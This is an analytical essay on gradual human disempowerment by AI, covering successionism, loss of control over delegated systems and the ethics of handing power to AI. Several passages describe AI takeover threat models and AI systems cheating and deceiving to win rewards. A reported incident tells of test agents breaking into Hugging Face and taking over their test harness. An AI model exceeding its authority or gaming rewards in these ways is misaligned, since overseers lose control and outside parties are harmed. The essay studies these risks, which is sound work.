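One idea that could spread is successionism, the belief that AI should replace humanity or that it would be good if it did. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) gives a reason it might do so, whether or not it is true: it relieves a conflict for people who build AI. They know the arguments that AI could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good. It is sad to think that machines will make human achievements irrelevant, and frightening to think that they might kill everyone. Successionism lets builders believe instead that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

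Ideas that could lead people to stop caring who holds power already exist. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has compared AI to children who must be allowed to grow up. Others say that humans are too cruel or stupid to deserve the future, or that automation will come whatever anyone does. Some AI characters promote similar ideas, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious may persuade its users to protect it.

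One reader objected that this explanation is too convenient for someone who already thinks successionism is false. People might believe successionism because they found the arguments convincing, and almost any belief relieves some discomfort. Believing that humans must stay in charge, for example, may comfort people who fear becoming irrelevant. Kulveit considers successionism less common than other ways of easing the conflict, such as believing that AI will be safer if responsible people build it first. His essay plausibly explains how successionism could spread, but it has no data on how many people believe it.

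Ordinary people could accept AI rule because they care little about the distant future, like the leaders who might accept a hundred good years before their AI took over. Suppose an arrangement with AI gives someone 1 extra unit of benefit every year, but also takes away 10 units a year from the fiftieth year onwards. If they discount the future by 5% a year, the later loss counts as only 0.77 units (10 × 0.95^50), less than the 1-unit gain, so they accept. If they discount it by 4%, the loss counts as 1.3 units and they refuse, so a small difference in patience changes the decision. Many people are more patient on behalf of their children than for themselves, so parents would be less likely to accept.

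### Elites who stop caring

Rulers and owners read, watch and talk to AI like everyone else, so it could persuade them too. One commenter on Davidson's post compared them to the kings and aristocrats of eighteenth-century Europe. Most of the best writers then were commoners or minor nobles, and many argued that the people should have more power. Some aristocrats read them, agreed, and gave up more power than they had to. In the same way, future elites might give power to AI if the most entertaining and convincing writers are AI systems that argue for it.

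The commenter thought that fear of revolution had done more than books to weaken kings. The two are hard to separate in French history. On the night of 4 August 1789, after peasants had been burning manor houses for weeks, nobles in the National Assembly gave up many of their feudal privileges in what looked like a burst of generosity.

The commenter also saw an important difference between Voltaire and AI. The court of Louis XVI might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered the aristocracy, but no such writer existed. AI would make wit abundant. Supporters of human rule might still produce enough good material to compete even if they paid for only 1% of AI-made writing and supporters of AI rule paid for the rest. Readers could choose the side they found more appealing. The commenter added that Voltaire had succeeded partly because he was right about many things.

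This reply is more convincing about the general public than about the heads of AI companies. Voltaire had to persuade aristocrats to accept ideas that made them look bad, but successionism makes the builders of AI look like the most important people in history, so the people who could act on it would be easier to persuade. A few powerful people already find such ideas attractive. In 2015, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", meaning an unfair preference for his own species.

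But elites also have more to lose than the public, and a billionaire could pay people to argue against her AI's advice. Indifference would probably need to spread through a whole social circle of elites, because if one owner gave up power, another would usually take it.

### The sense that resistance is useless

People can care about who holds power and still do nothing. Chooi told CBS News that many people feel "very powerless" about gradual disempowerment, because a solution would need effort from the whole of society. Each person can see that refusing to use AI would leave them worse off and have almost no effect on the outcome.

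Experience with governments could strengthen this feeling. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns. It also cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Someone who distrusts the companies and thinks the government ignores the public has little reason to attend the next consultation.

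A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how such people might stay silent even if most of them wanted change. Suppose 100 people would each join a protest once enough others had. One would start alone, one would join after 1 other person, one after 2, and so on up to 99. The first protester brings out the second, those two bring out the third, and eventually all 100 have joined. But if the person who would have joined after 1 other waits for 2 instead, nobody joins the first protester.

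The two crowds have almost the same opinions and would be hard to tell apart in a survey. A ruler with good surveillance might need to find and stop only the first person. A small success could also start a protest that had seemed impossible. In 2023, for example, Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI, which gave other workers a reason to think that resistance might be worthwhile.

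### Would people really stay passive?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe many ways in which a loss of human influence could lead to further losses, but almost none in which it would make people resist. He considers this implausible because disruptive technologies have repeatedly led to organised opposition.

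His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. It also punished the farm workers harshly, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the same scale.

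Jedlička expects opposition to AI to have some advantages over these movements. Like Turchin, he thinks highly skilled workers may be better at organising. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value, which psychologists call reactance. An AI system that constantly told people what to do might therefore lead some to rebel, even as others came to depend on it. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or relationships depend on AI, and radicals who have lost their work or independence because of it.

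He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives. If enough people believed that AI was about to take their jobs, they might elect a government that prevented it, making their prediction false. Countries would also react differently, so AI might gain control in one and face strict limits in another.

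Some people already oppose AI. Jedlička lists hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and union action such as the writers' strike. He accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Support for regulation is much broader. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found strong support in all seven countries they studied. People generally put safety before innovation and preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies.

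These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public has stopped caring, although wanting rules for AI is different from caring who holds power. In the BCG survey, the most common worry was job loss, which 32% of respondents mentioned. Someone who opposes AI for that reason might stop opposing it once the government replaced their wages, even if the payment came with less influence over the government.

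Jedlička's criticism is also less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues than it first appears, because they do consider revolt but expect automated police and surveillance to prevent it from succeeding. The disagreement is therefore largely about when people would revolt. People could force real concessions if they rebelled while companies still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. But comfort, trust in AI or the lack of a clear event to react to might delay them until those needs had gone, and they might then achieve very little even if they were just as angry.

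Jedlička accepts that some of the futures he describes could end in disempowerment despite resistance, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. A failed revolt could also strengthen the existing system for decades, because the revolt's leaders would be in prison and a frightened public might welcome the automated police that had restored order.

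## When does a gradual transfer become a loss of control?

A gradual transfer of power to AI becomes a loss of control when people can no longer influence the AI systems that run important parts of society and have no realistic way to regain that influence. Handing over a task isn't enough by itself, because people can often take it back. Their ability to do so depends on things that contracts and laws rarely cover, such as whether anyone still knows how to do the work, so a country could lose control years before anyone noticed.

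### Delegation that people can withdraw

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the ways AI could permanently ruin humanity's future. It counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining that influence.

To have meaningful influence, people need to be able in practice to shape what AI systems aim for, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI works, but they don't have to supervise every decision or understand every machine.

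Suppose two hospitals let AI read all their scans, under identical contracts that they can cancel at a month's notice. One still employs radiologists, who read some scans without help to stay in practice. The other has laid off its radiologists. Only the first could cancel its contract and go back to human readers without harming patients. The second could still switch to another supplier's AI, so it hasn't lost control either. It would lose control if that option disappeared too, for instance because every supplier used the same underlying model.

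Someone can also lose influence without losing the ability to regain it, or the reverse. A government whose AI systems stop following its orders for a week has no influence over them that week, but it recovers if engineers can restart them. A president whose automated army obeys every order still has influence, but would have no way to regain it if the army stopped obeying.

It is hard to prove that a loss of control is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't show that recovery is impossible. Recovery may also be possible in principle but so slow and harmful that no government would choose it, for example if it would take thirty years and leave cities without food.

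### What closes the way back

People lose skills they don't use. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed some years later because an enemy could attack satellite navigation. It could do this because some people still knew how to teach it. If a profession stopped recruiting for forty years while AI did its work, people hired to take over from the AI might have to learn from old manuals or from the AI itself.

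Switching off AI could also stop services that people need every day. If a hospital's AI fails for an afternoon, staff can postpone operations. But if the same model also balances the power grid, clears bank payments and schedules food deliveries, shutting it down could hurt more people than the original fault. The minister who ordered the shutdown would be blamed for that damage and might get no credit for the harm the shutdown prevented.

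Pausing AI development can let rivals get ahead, even if everything keeps running. Suppose one country's AI is four months ahead of another's, and the leader stops for six months to fix a fault. If the other country carries on at the same pace, it ends up two months ahead. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks an agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to slow development. But Reed quotes him as saying that the heads of AI companies are interested only in steps that others would take too.

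Officials who want to take back a system first have to know that something is wrong with it. In October 2026, Paul Christiano predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and would need AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Officials who relied on such reviews could, like the battery company's auditor, miss any fault that the reviewing AI shared with the AI it reviewed.

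Finally, someone has to enforce the decision. Today a government can send police and engineers into a data centre to disconnect the power, but automated guards that took orders from the system inside could keep them out. Losing the ability to enforce the decision could make it impossible to regain control, while the other losses would mostly make it slow and expensive.

### Taking back a benefits system after ten years

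Suppose a country's benefits office employs 10,000 caseworkers, who decide payments for 4 million households. The office gives these decisions to an AI system and stops recruiting, and 15% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year. After ten years, about 1,970 are left (10,000 × 0.85^10). A new government then finds that the system has been wrongly cutting off people who move house often, and decides to give the work back to people.

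If each experienced caseworker can train one recruit a year, and recruits can train others the year after, the number of caseworkers doubles every year. The office would be back above 10,000 in three years. But parliament also changed the rules because the AI could handle any amount of detail, letting it adjust every payment weekly using hundreds of facts about each household. If a person takes eight times as long to decide a case under these rules, the office needs 80,000 caseworkers.

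| Years since automation | Experienced staff left | Years to reach 10,000 | Years to reach 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,437 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,969 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 388 | 5 | 8 |

Waiting from year 10 to year 20 adds two years to the recovery, and the complicated rules add three. The government could simplify the rules first, but some families would lose money and might vote against it. Six years is also longer than one term in most democracies, so the next government could cancel the plan before it was complete.

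Meanwhile, families need their payments. The office could switch off the AI and repeat everyone's last payment. But if 1% of households have a change in circumstances each week that affects what they are owed, about 10% of payments would be out of date after ten weeks and 41% after a year. That might be tolerable during a short repair, but not during six years of training, so the office would have to keep using the faulty system while preparing to replace it.

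If a tax office stopped using AI, its inspectors would have to work by hand while companies kept using AI to find gaps in the law. Revenue could fall just when the government needed money to hire people.

Replacing the AI with a different one would be much easier. The office could run both systems side by side and have its caseworkers examine the households on which the systems disagreed. If they disagreed about 2% of households, caseworkers would have 80,000 cases to examine, or about 41 each. This wouldn't reveal mistakes that both systems made, but the government could realistically correct many others, so it has not lost control in year 10. It might have lost control by year 40, when about 15 caseworkers would be left, especially if the only other AI came from the same supplier and the state's auditors relied on it too.

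Governments have withdrawn automated systems before. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used automated comparisons of tax and benefit records to demand money back from welfare recipients. The calculation was crude and unlawful, and the government abandoned the scheme and repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. It ran for more than four years, even though lawyers and journalists could check the arithmetic by hand.

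### How slow dependence could help a sudden seizure

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. AI companies' tests for dangerous abilities typically cover the sudden kind, along with hacking and weapons of mass destruction. These tests can show whether a model can break into a computer, but not whether a government ministry could still work without the model.

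| | Sudden seizure | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Perhaps days or months | Years or decades |
| Intent | AI systems work to defeat people's attempts to stop them | Nobody needs to intend it |
| Warning signs | Agents exceed their permissions or hide what they have done | Staff lose skills, backups go untested, and only AI can check AI |

Chin also distinguishes direct routes to harm from non-linear ones, in which every part may work as intended and the harm comes from how the parts interact. A gradual loss of control could easily be non-linear. Investigators would then find no broken component or culprit, which would make it harder to persuade anyone to act.

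Gradual dependence could make it easier for an AI system to seize power. A system that already ran a country's payments and police rosters would not have to break into them. Fewer people would be able to notice a strange instruction, and those who did might be used to following instructions they didn't understand. Switching everything off in response would also do more damage than it would today.

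Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it. Applied to loss of control, their reasoning gives

risk of permanent loss = chance of a catastrophe × chance of failing to recover + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attempted seizure that causes a catastrophe. If people would recover nine times out of ten, the first term of the sum is 1%. If years of dependence have reduced their chance of recovery to 40%, the first term is 6%, even though the AI is no more likely to attempt a seizure. If easier access also doubles the chance of a catastrophe, it is 12%. The last term covers gradual loss without any seizure, so counting only catastrophes leaves it out.

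A failed attempt to seize power could also speed up the gradual transfer. Governments might decide that only AI could react quickly enough to stop the next attempt, and hand over more of their defences to it.

### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Christiano's 2019 essay described both a slow loss of influence and a sudden one, but he now considers the sudden kind urgent. In September 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. He gave the Hinton Lectures in November, speaking only for himself.

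He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In the version Christiano and Wiblin published, a takeover means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. A president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Such a takeover would meet the first part of the test, and probably the second.

He starts with training, which rewards AI systems for high scores. These systems increasingly cheat and deceive people to get those scores, and penalizing them sometimes makes them cheat more cleverly. He also expects AI to automate AI research, which could soon produce billions of agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. Such agents could use hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons against people. He recommends openness about risks, shared safety standards and international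 coordination, and thinks developers should probably slow down now.

Christiano gave these estimates on several occasions, and they depend on different conditions. The September figures come from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), and the two most recent rows come from Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
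| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| 9 September | The same within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | Development as fast and easy as possible | Roughly a coin flip |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | All things considered | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | No slowdown | Perhaps one in three |

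He added in the interview that the one-year risk would be well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He describes such numbers as subjective opinions, and they may have changed less than it seems. As a ratio, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%. But he became more worried about speed. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), within two months he raised his estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he has little confidence in.

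Part of his evidence is a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and complete about 40% now. He also says AI made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous ten years. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar view of the pace, but Infobae reports they could not publish their results. Outsiders therefore cannot check some of the most important evidence.

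Much of the risk depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, a takeover risk above 10% implies that people would lose control in more than 30% of the cases where it arrives. If the chance of it arriving were only 3%, the same 30% would put the risk at about 1%. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean rapid progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

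Christiano also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He argues that a company might later need to pause because its AI had become dangerous, and that a pause would achieve little if a rival had stolen the same AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thinks the security work could take six to twelve months and admits that few people share his view.

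### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also gained control of the OpenAI system that ran the test. Christiano says they were trying to get a good score. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers a week later, on 20 July.

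The incident is good evidence that large numbers of agents can exceed their authority without anyone telling them to, and that their developer can be slow to notice. It is not evidence that they can hold on to power, because OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what had happened, and nothing essential depended on them. Christiano argues that the incident resembled the early stages of a takeover attempt, but he acknowledges that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

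He thinks people might struggle to recover from a similar incident with a much stronger model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the interview on his blog thezvi, agrees but suspects many people won't. He lists ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might stop once it had its reward, or hold back because of the risks, or people might notice while they could still undo the damage.

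An essay in the Breakthrough Journal is more sceptical. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The agents had learned to cheat because training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and weak containment, and deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and argues that people have generalised from them far beyond the test conditions.

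This explanation of the cheating is close to Christiano's, but the essay differs from him on whether better containment and ordinary safeguards would keep working as AI became more capable. The essay is right that the conditions were unusual, and that an incident in a test is weak evidence about products with their safeguards on. But the containment failed in a way that mattered, because Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. Whether the AI had a will of its own also matters less than the essay implies, since people could be just as unable to stop a system without one.

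### Would slow change leave time to respond?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson says he would leave most work on the problem until later, when people could study it as it happened and use AI to respond. He says a takeover by AI or a coup by humans, by contrast, may become obvious only when it is too late to respond and powerful opponents are resisting. He adds that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to act.

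The benefits office example partly supports this argument. If honest AI tutors let each experienced caseworker train three recruits a year instead of one, the number of caseworkers would quadruple each year and reach 80,000 in three years instead of six. Waiting could also save money. If the AI never went wrong, a government that had kept 10,000 people in unnecessary jobs for ten years would have wasted a great deal.

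A gradual transfer gives people time to respond, but that time is useful only if they act while they can still reverse the transfer. If a government takes three years to agree that there is a problem and six to retrain its staff, it has to start at least nine years before it needs them. Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that even a simple fault can last for years after people start complaining. People might also unite behind a solution too late, because those who most want to stop the process may be the ones who have already lost influence, while those still in charge are doing well.

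Davidson's argument is also weaker if gradual dependence makes a sudden seizure easier. A country could have twenty years to deal with its dependence on AI but only a few days to respond to an attack that exploited it. Davidson considers takeovers and coups urgent, so he has reason to want some of the work on dependence done early, particularly in the army, the power grid and the payment system, where a seizure would do the most harm.

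## Would a willing handover of power to AI be wrong?

A willing handover of power to AI would be wrong if the AI systems that stood to gain had talked people into it, or if it were permanent and the AI turned out not to deserve their trust. A handover is harder to object to if people could cancel it and the AI governed better than they do. Whether it would still be wrong then depends on whether self-government matters for its own sake. Many people who accept a handover do so because they expect the alternatives to be worse, so the answer also depends on what would happen without one.

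### What people would hand over

*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and points out that either can happen without the other. A defence ministry that approves every order itself, but lets AI write all the software in its weapons, has handed over a lot of trust but few decisions. A city that lets AI set its bus timetable has handed over a decision but very little trust, since the worst the AI could do is make people late. The moral question is most serious when a government hands over both in areas such as the army, the courts and lawmaking.

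People might still have a role after a handover. The post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that AI systems would consult people about their values and about subjects the AI hasn't mastered, perhaps including philosophy. The AI would show people different plans for the future and revise the plans in response. A commenter replied that people who only reviewed proposals would slowly lose the ability to judge them, so the consultation could be nearly worthless a generation later, even if the AI always listened.

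### The case for letting AI govern

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks aligned AI could be better in every respect, so refusing to give it control could be a grave mistake. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

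Davidson also argues that a handover to aligned AI could increase people's effective control. Today, for example, voters who want a clean river have to hope that a minister understands the problem and resists lobbying by a factory upstream. If an aligned AI carried out their wishes, they would make fewer decisions but be more likely to get a clean river.

Supporters of handover often mention self-driving cars, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios. The argument is that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, it might be unethical to keep people in charge. But passengers in a self-driving car still choose where to go, and anyone can count crashes. Governments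 have to choose between conflicting goals, and people disagree about what should count as success.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect. One reason is that people have often been wrong about morality. An AI permanently committed to the common opinions of 1700, for example, would have defended slavery. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only once the systems were aligned, coherent and well tested. But tests done before the handover would give less evidence about the values an AI might reach after a century of reflection than about its values at the time. People who disliked the later values might be unable to tell whether the AI had learned something about morality or made a mistake.

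Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects government by AI even if it would make better decisions. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he points out that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it is faster and more decisive than democracy. He doubts the claim, but thinks people should keep their legitimacy and self-determination even if it is true, and he applies the same argument to AI.

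This objection is strong against a handover that a company or a president imposes, but weaker against one that people vote for and can cancel, because they would still be determining their own future. It also won't persuade someone who cares only about results. Davidson thinks what matters is whether decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted.

### Would AI successors have a claim to power?

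Some critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis think human rule has no special moral claim. They argue that if AI systems can be better or worse off, their interests should count too, and it is arbitrary to favour biological minds over silicon ones. They add that people could do well as a minority. A retired woman does no work and could not defend herself against the rest of society, but she can live on her savings because the law protects her.

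Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year, while AI systems own 1% and earn 10%. If nobody spends anything, AI systems will own half of the total after about 99 years, but people will be 125 times as rich as they were. However, people would keep this wealth only if courts and police continued to protect it. AI might run both by then, and people might have no way to enforce their property rights against it.

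Having interests also doesn't give anyone a right to rule. Children, for example, can't vote even though their interests count. And if AI systems had an equal vote, a party could win an election by making ten million copies of an AI supporter. If AI systems do have interests, that is a better argument for protecting them from mistreatment, or for giving them some share of power, than for handing them all of it.

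AI systems might have no experiences. A civilisation made up only of such systems could build cities and explore the galaxy with no one there to enjoy it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared this to a Disneyland without children. If such systems replaced humanity, nearly everything of value might disappear even if the economy kept growing. This is a stronger objection to replacing people than to letting AI govern them, since a system might not need to feel anything to run a good health service.

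The economist Robin Hanson argues that every generation eventually loses control of the world to successors with different values, and that few people think their ancestors should have been able to prevent this. A Roman senator might have been appalled by the abolition of slavery, and a medieval bishop by religious freedom. Hanson regards AI systems as a kind of descendant because they learn from human writing.

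His argument is a good reason not to insist that our successors share today's values. But children grow up with their parents and have the same basic needs, so people can usually expect their grandchildren to care about food, friendship and pain. AI successors might have much less in common with us. People can also object to particular successors even though values have always changed. For example, if someone's grandchildren were planning to bring back slavery, it would be reasonable to try to stop them.

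### Could people really agree to it?

If an elderly patient leaves her house to her doctor, a court may ask whether he influenced her and whether she had independent advice. A public vote on handing power to AI could raise the same questions. AI systems are already more persuasive than professional canvassers, and the companies that supply them might gain from a vote in favour. Independent advice would be hard to get if the journalists and experts voters trusted relied on the same systems.

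Davidson himself describes how people might support a handover for bad reasons. In his most convincing story of total displacement, people gain an advantage over each other by giving more resources to misaligned AI, then adopt beliefs that excuse this. Some come to believe in AI rights, and others claim not to care what happens in twenty years. If an AI's goal is to make paperclips, they ask "who am I to judge?" even when the AI is achieving nothing of value by their own standards.

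People might also be happy under AI rule only because they had got used to having no power. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Jon Elster's example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen often cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which nearly half of widowers but hardly any widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows generally had harder lives. People could probably get used to having no vote in the same way.

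Mills reports that Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors". A well-treated Labrador may be content, but its owner decides whether it has puppies and when a vet puts it down. People in that position might also be content, but this would only show that their rulers treated them well, not that humans had been right to give up control.

Taken too far, this argument could dismiss almost anyone's opinion. Someone might think carefully about politics, decide that it is tedious and sincerely prefer to leave it to a capable AI. Most people also leave growing food to others, and we don't assume they were fooled into doing so. Contentment is better evidence when people still have an alternative. For example, a region could try AI government for ten years while its neighbour kept human politicians, and then let its voters choose between the two systems. If most chose AI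 after living under both, it would be hard to call their preference a mere adaptation.

The same doubt applies to AI systems. If developers trained an AI to enjoy serving people, its contentment would be weak evidence that they were treating it well.

Some people accept a handover because they think they have no choice. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who says that permanent rule by AI is not his preferred outcome. He expects it because he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence, and he finds it much better than everyone dying. His agreement is closer to giving in to a threat than to consent, and it would tell us more about what he wanted if he believed he could refuse.

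A handover would bind future people, who can't consent to it. This doesn't rule it out by itself, since every constitution also binds people who are not yet born, but later generations can usually amend a constitution and might not be able to reverse a handover. Thomas Jefferson suggested that every constitution should expire after 19 years so that each generation could choose its own. An AI government could have a similar limit, but the limit would have little effect unless people still had the skills and the force to end the arrangement when it expired.

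Permanently handing power to AI would take away the freedom that made the choice worth respecting. John Stuart Mill used this argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery, and he had in mind people who gave up only their own freedom. Voters who permanently handed over power would also give up their grandchildren's freedom.

### How handover compares with the alternatives

Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog thezvi that the proposed alternatives to a handover are either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he sees is not building superintelligent AI. If someone does build it, power could stay with institutions that answer to the public, or a few people could use obedient AI to rule everyone else.

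A simple model with invented values shows how the choice depends on trust in AI and in people. On its scale, the best possible future is 100 and a permanent disaster is 0.

- A permanent handover is worth 95 if the AI is aligned and 0 if it is not.
- Human rule is worth 80 if institutions keep rulers answerable to the public, and 30 if a few people take over.
- If the AI is misaligned, people who have kept control manage to correct it half of the time. Otherwise the result is 0.

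If a is the chance that the AI is aligned and h the chance that institutions hold, a handover is worth 95a on average. Human rule is worth

(1 + a)/2 × (30 + 50h)

The last column of the table shows what happens if a few people are certain to take over, so that h is 0.

| Chance AI is aligned | Chance institutions hold | Handover | Human rule | Certain rule by a few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 19 | 42 | 18 |
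| 20% | 20% | 19 | 24 | 18 |
| 50% | 80% | 47.5 | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 20% | 47.5 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 85.5 | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| 90% | 20% | 85.5 | 38 | 28.5 |

If institutions have an 80% chance of holding, a handover is better only if the AI has more than a 58% chance of being aligned. That threshold falls to 27% if institutions have a 20% chance of holding, and to 19% if a few people are certain to take over. Two people with the same low trust in AI can therefore disagree about a handover because one has less trust in institutions.

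The result also depends on how bad it would be to live under a few powerful people. If they treated everyone fairly well, so that their rule was worth 60 instead of 30, a handover would be better than their rule only if the chance of alignment were above 46%.

Someone who agrees with Amodei might say that a future without self-government could never be worth more than 60, however well AI governed. On that view, human rule is better if institutions have an 80% chance of holding, even if the AI is certain to be aligned. But if institutions have only a 20% chance, a handover is still better when the chance of alignment is above 50%, because people would probably lose self-government anyway.

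The table leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being aligned and institutions have an 80% chance of holding. An immediate handover is then worth 66.5 and permanent human rule 59.5. Alternatively, people could keep control while they test the AI, and hand over power only if it passes. Suppose every aligned system passes the test, along with one in ten misaligned ones, and that if the AI fails, people do without it and keep ruling themselves. Even with a 10% chance of disaster during the wait, this plan is worth about 77. But if eight in ten misaligned systems passed, the plan would be worth only about 64, less than an immediate handover.

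Good tests could therefore matter more than settling the moral argument. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano says nobody can yet count on any proposed fix for AI that cheats and deceives people. If today's AI has at most a 50% chance of being aligned, an immediate handover is better in this model only if institutions have less than a two-thirds chance of holding. Waiting may also be difficult if rivals don't wait.

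People could also hand over some decisions and keep others. The newsletter Obsolete, which strongly opposes replacing people with AI, says handing over decisions has some merit where machines are better at getting what everyone wants. If robot surgeons became much safer than human ones, for example, it might be wrong to let humans operate. But Obsolete distinguishes sharply between individuals choosing to hand over particular decisions and a few technologists choosing permanently for everyone.

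### The dispute over "handoverism"

In late 2026, this argument became a public dispute between AI companies. Critics used the word "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should hand control of its future to an extremely powerful AI, which is the definition in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026). Others used it more loosely to mean expecting this to happen, whether or not one wants it to.

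In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball of OpenAI described the expectation that AI will sideline humans as a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture that OpenAI published as his personal view, he allows that people could benefit enormously if the machines valued them highly, but could also become less and less able to influence events.

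On 25 November, Mills reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said some employees agree that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. She also mentioned an old internal slide, made public in a lawsuit, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and quotes the phrase as part of a question about the company's vision for a better world.

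These are reports of what some employees believe, and Anthropic's stated policy is different. A spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. According to Amodei, Anthropic also said in early November that it did not expect Claude to be able to safely build new generations of frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

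Mills also listed remarks in which Amodei favoured giving AI more authority. Most of these were about particular tasks, such as making safety-critical decisions or directing scientific research. A passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* came closest to discussing government. It imagines an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He presented this as one possibility and suggested that the AI systems' judgements could derive from human values.

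Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that handing government to AI was a terrible idea. He said the report had confused AI running the world with AI driving a car or designing a drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, writes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two. For example, if AI designed every drug, wrote every program and planned every budget, elected politicians might have little left to decide.

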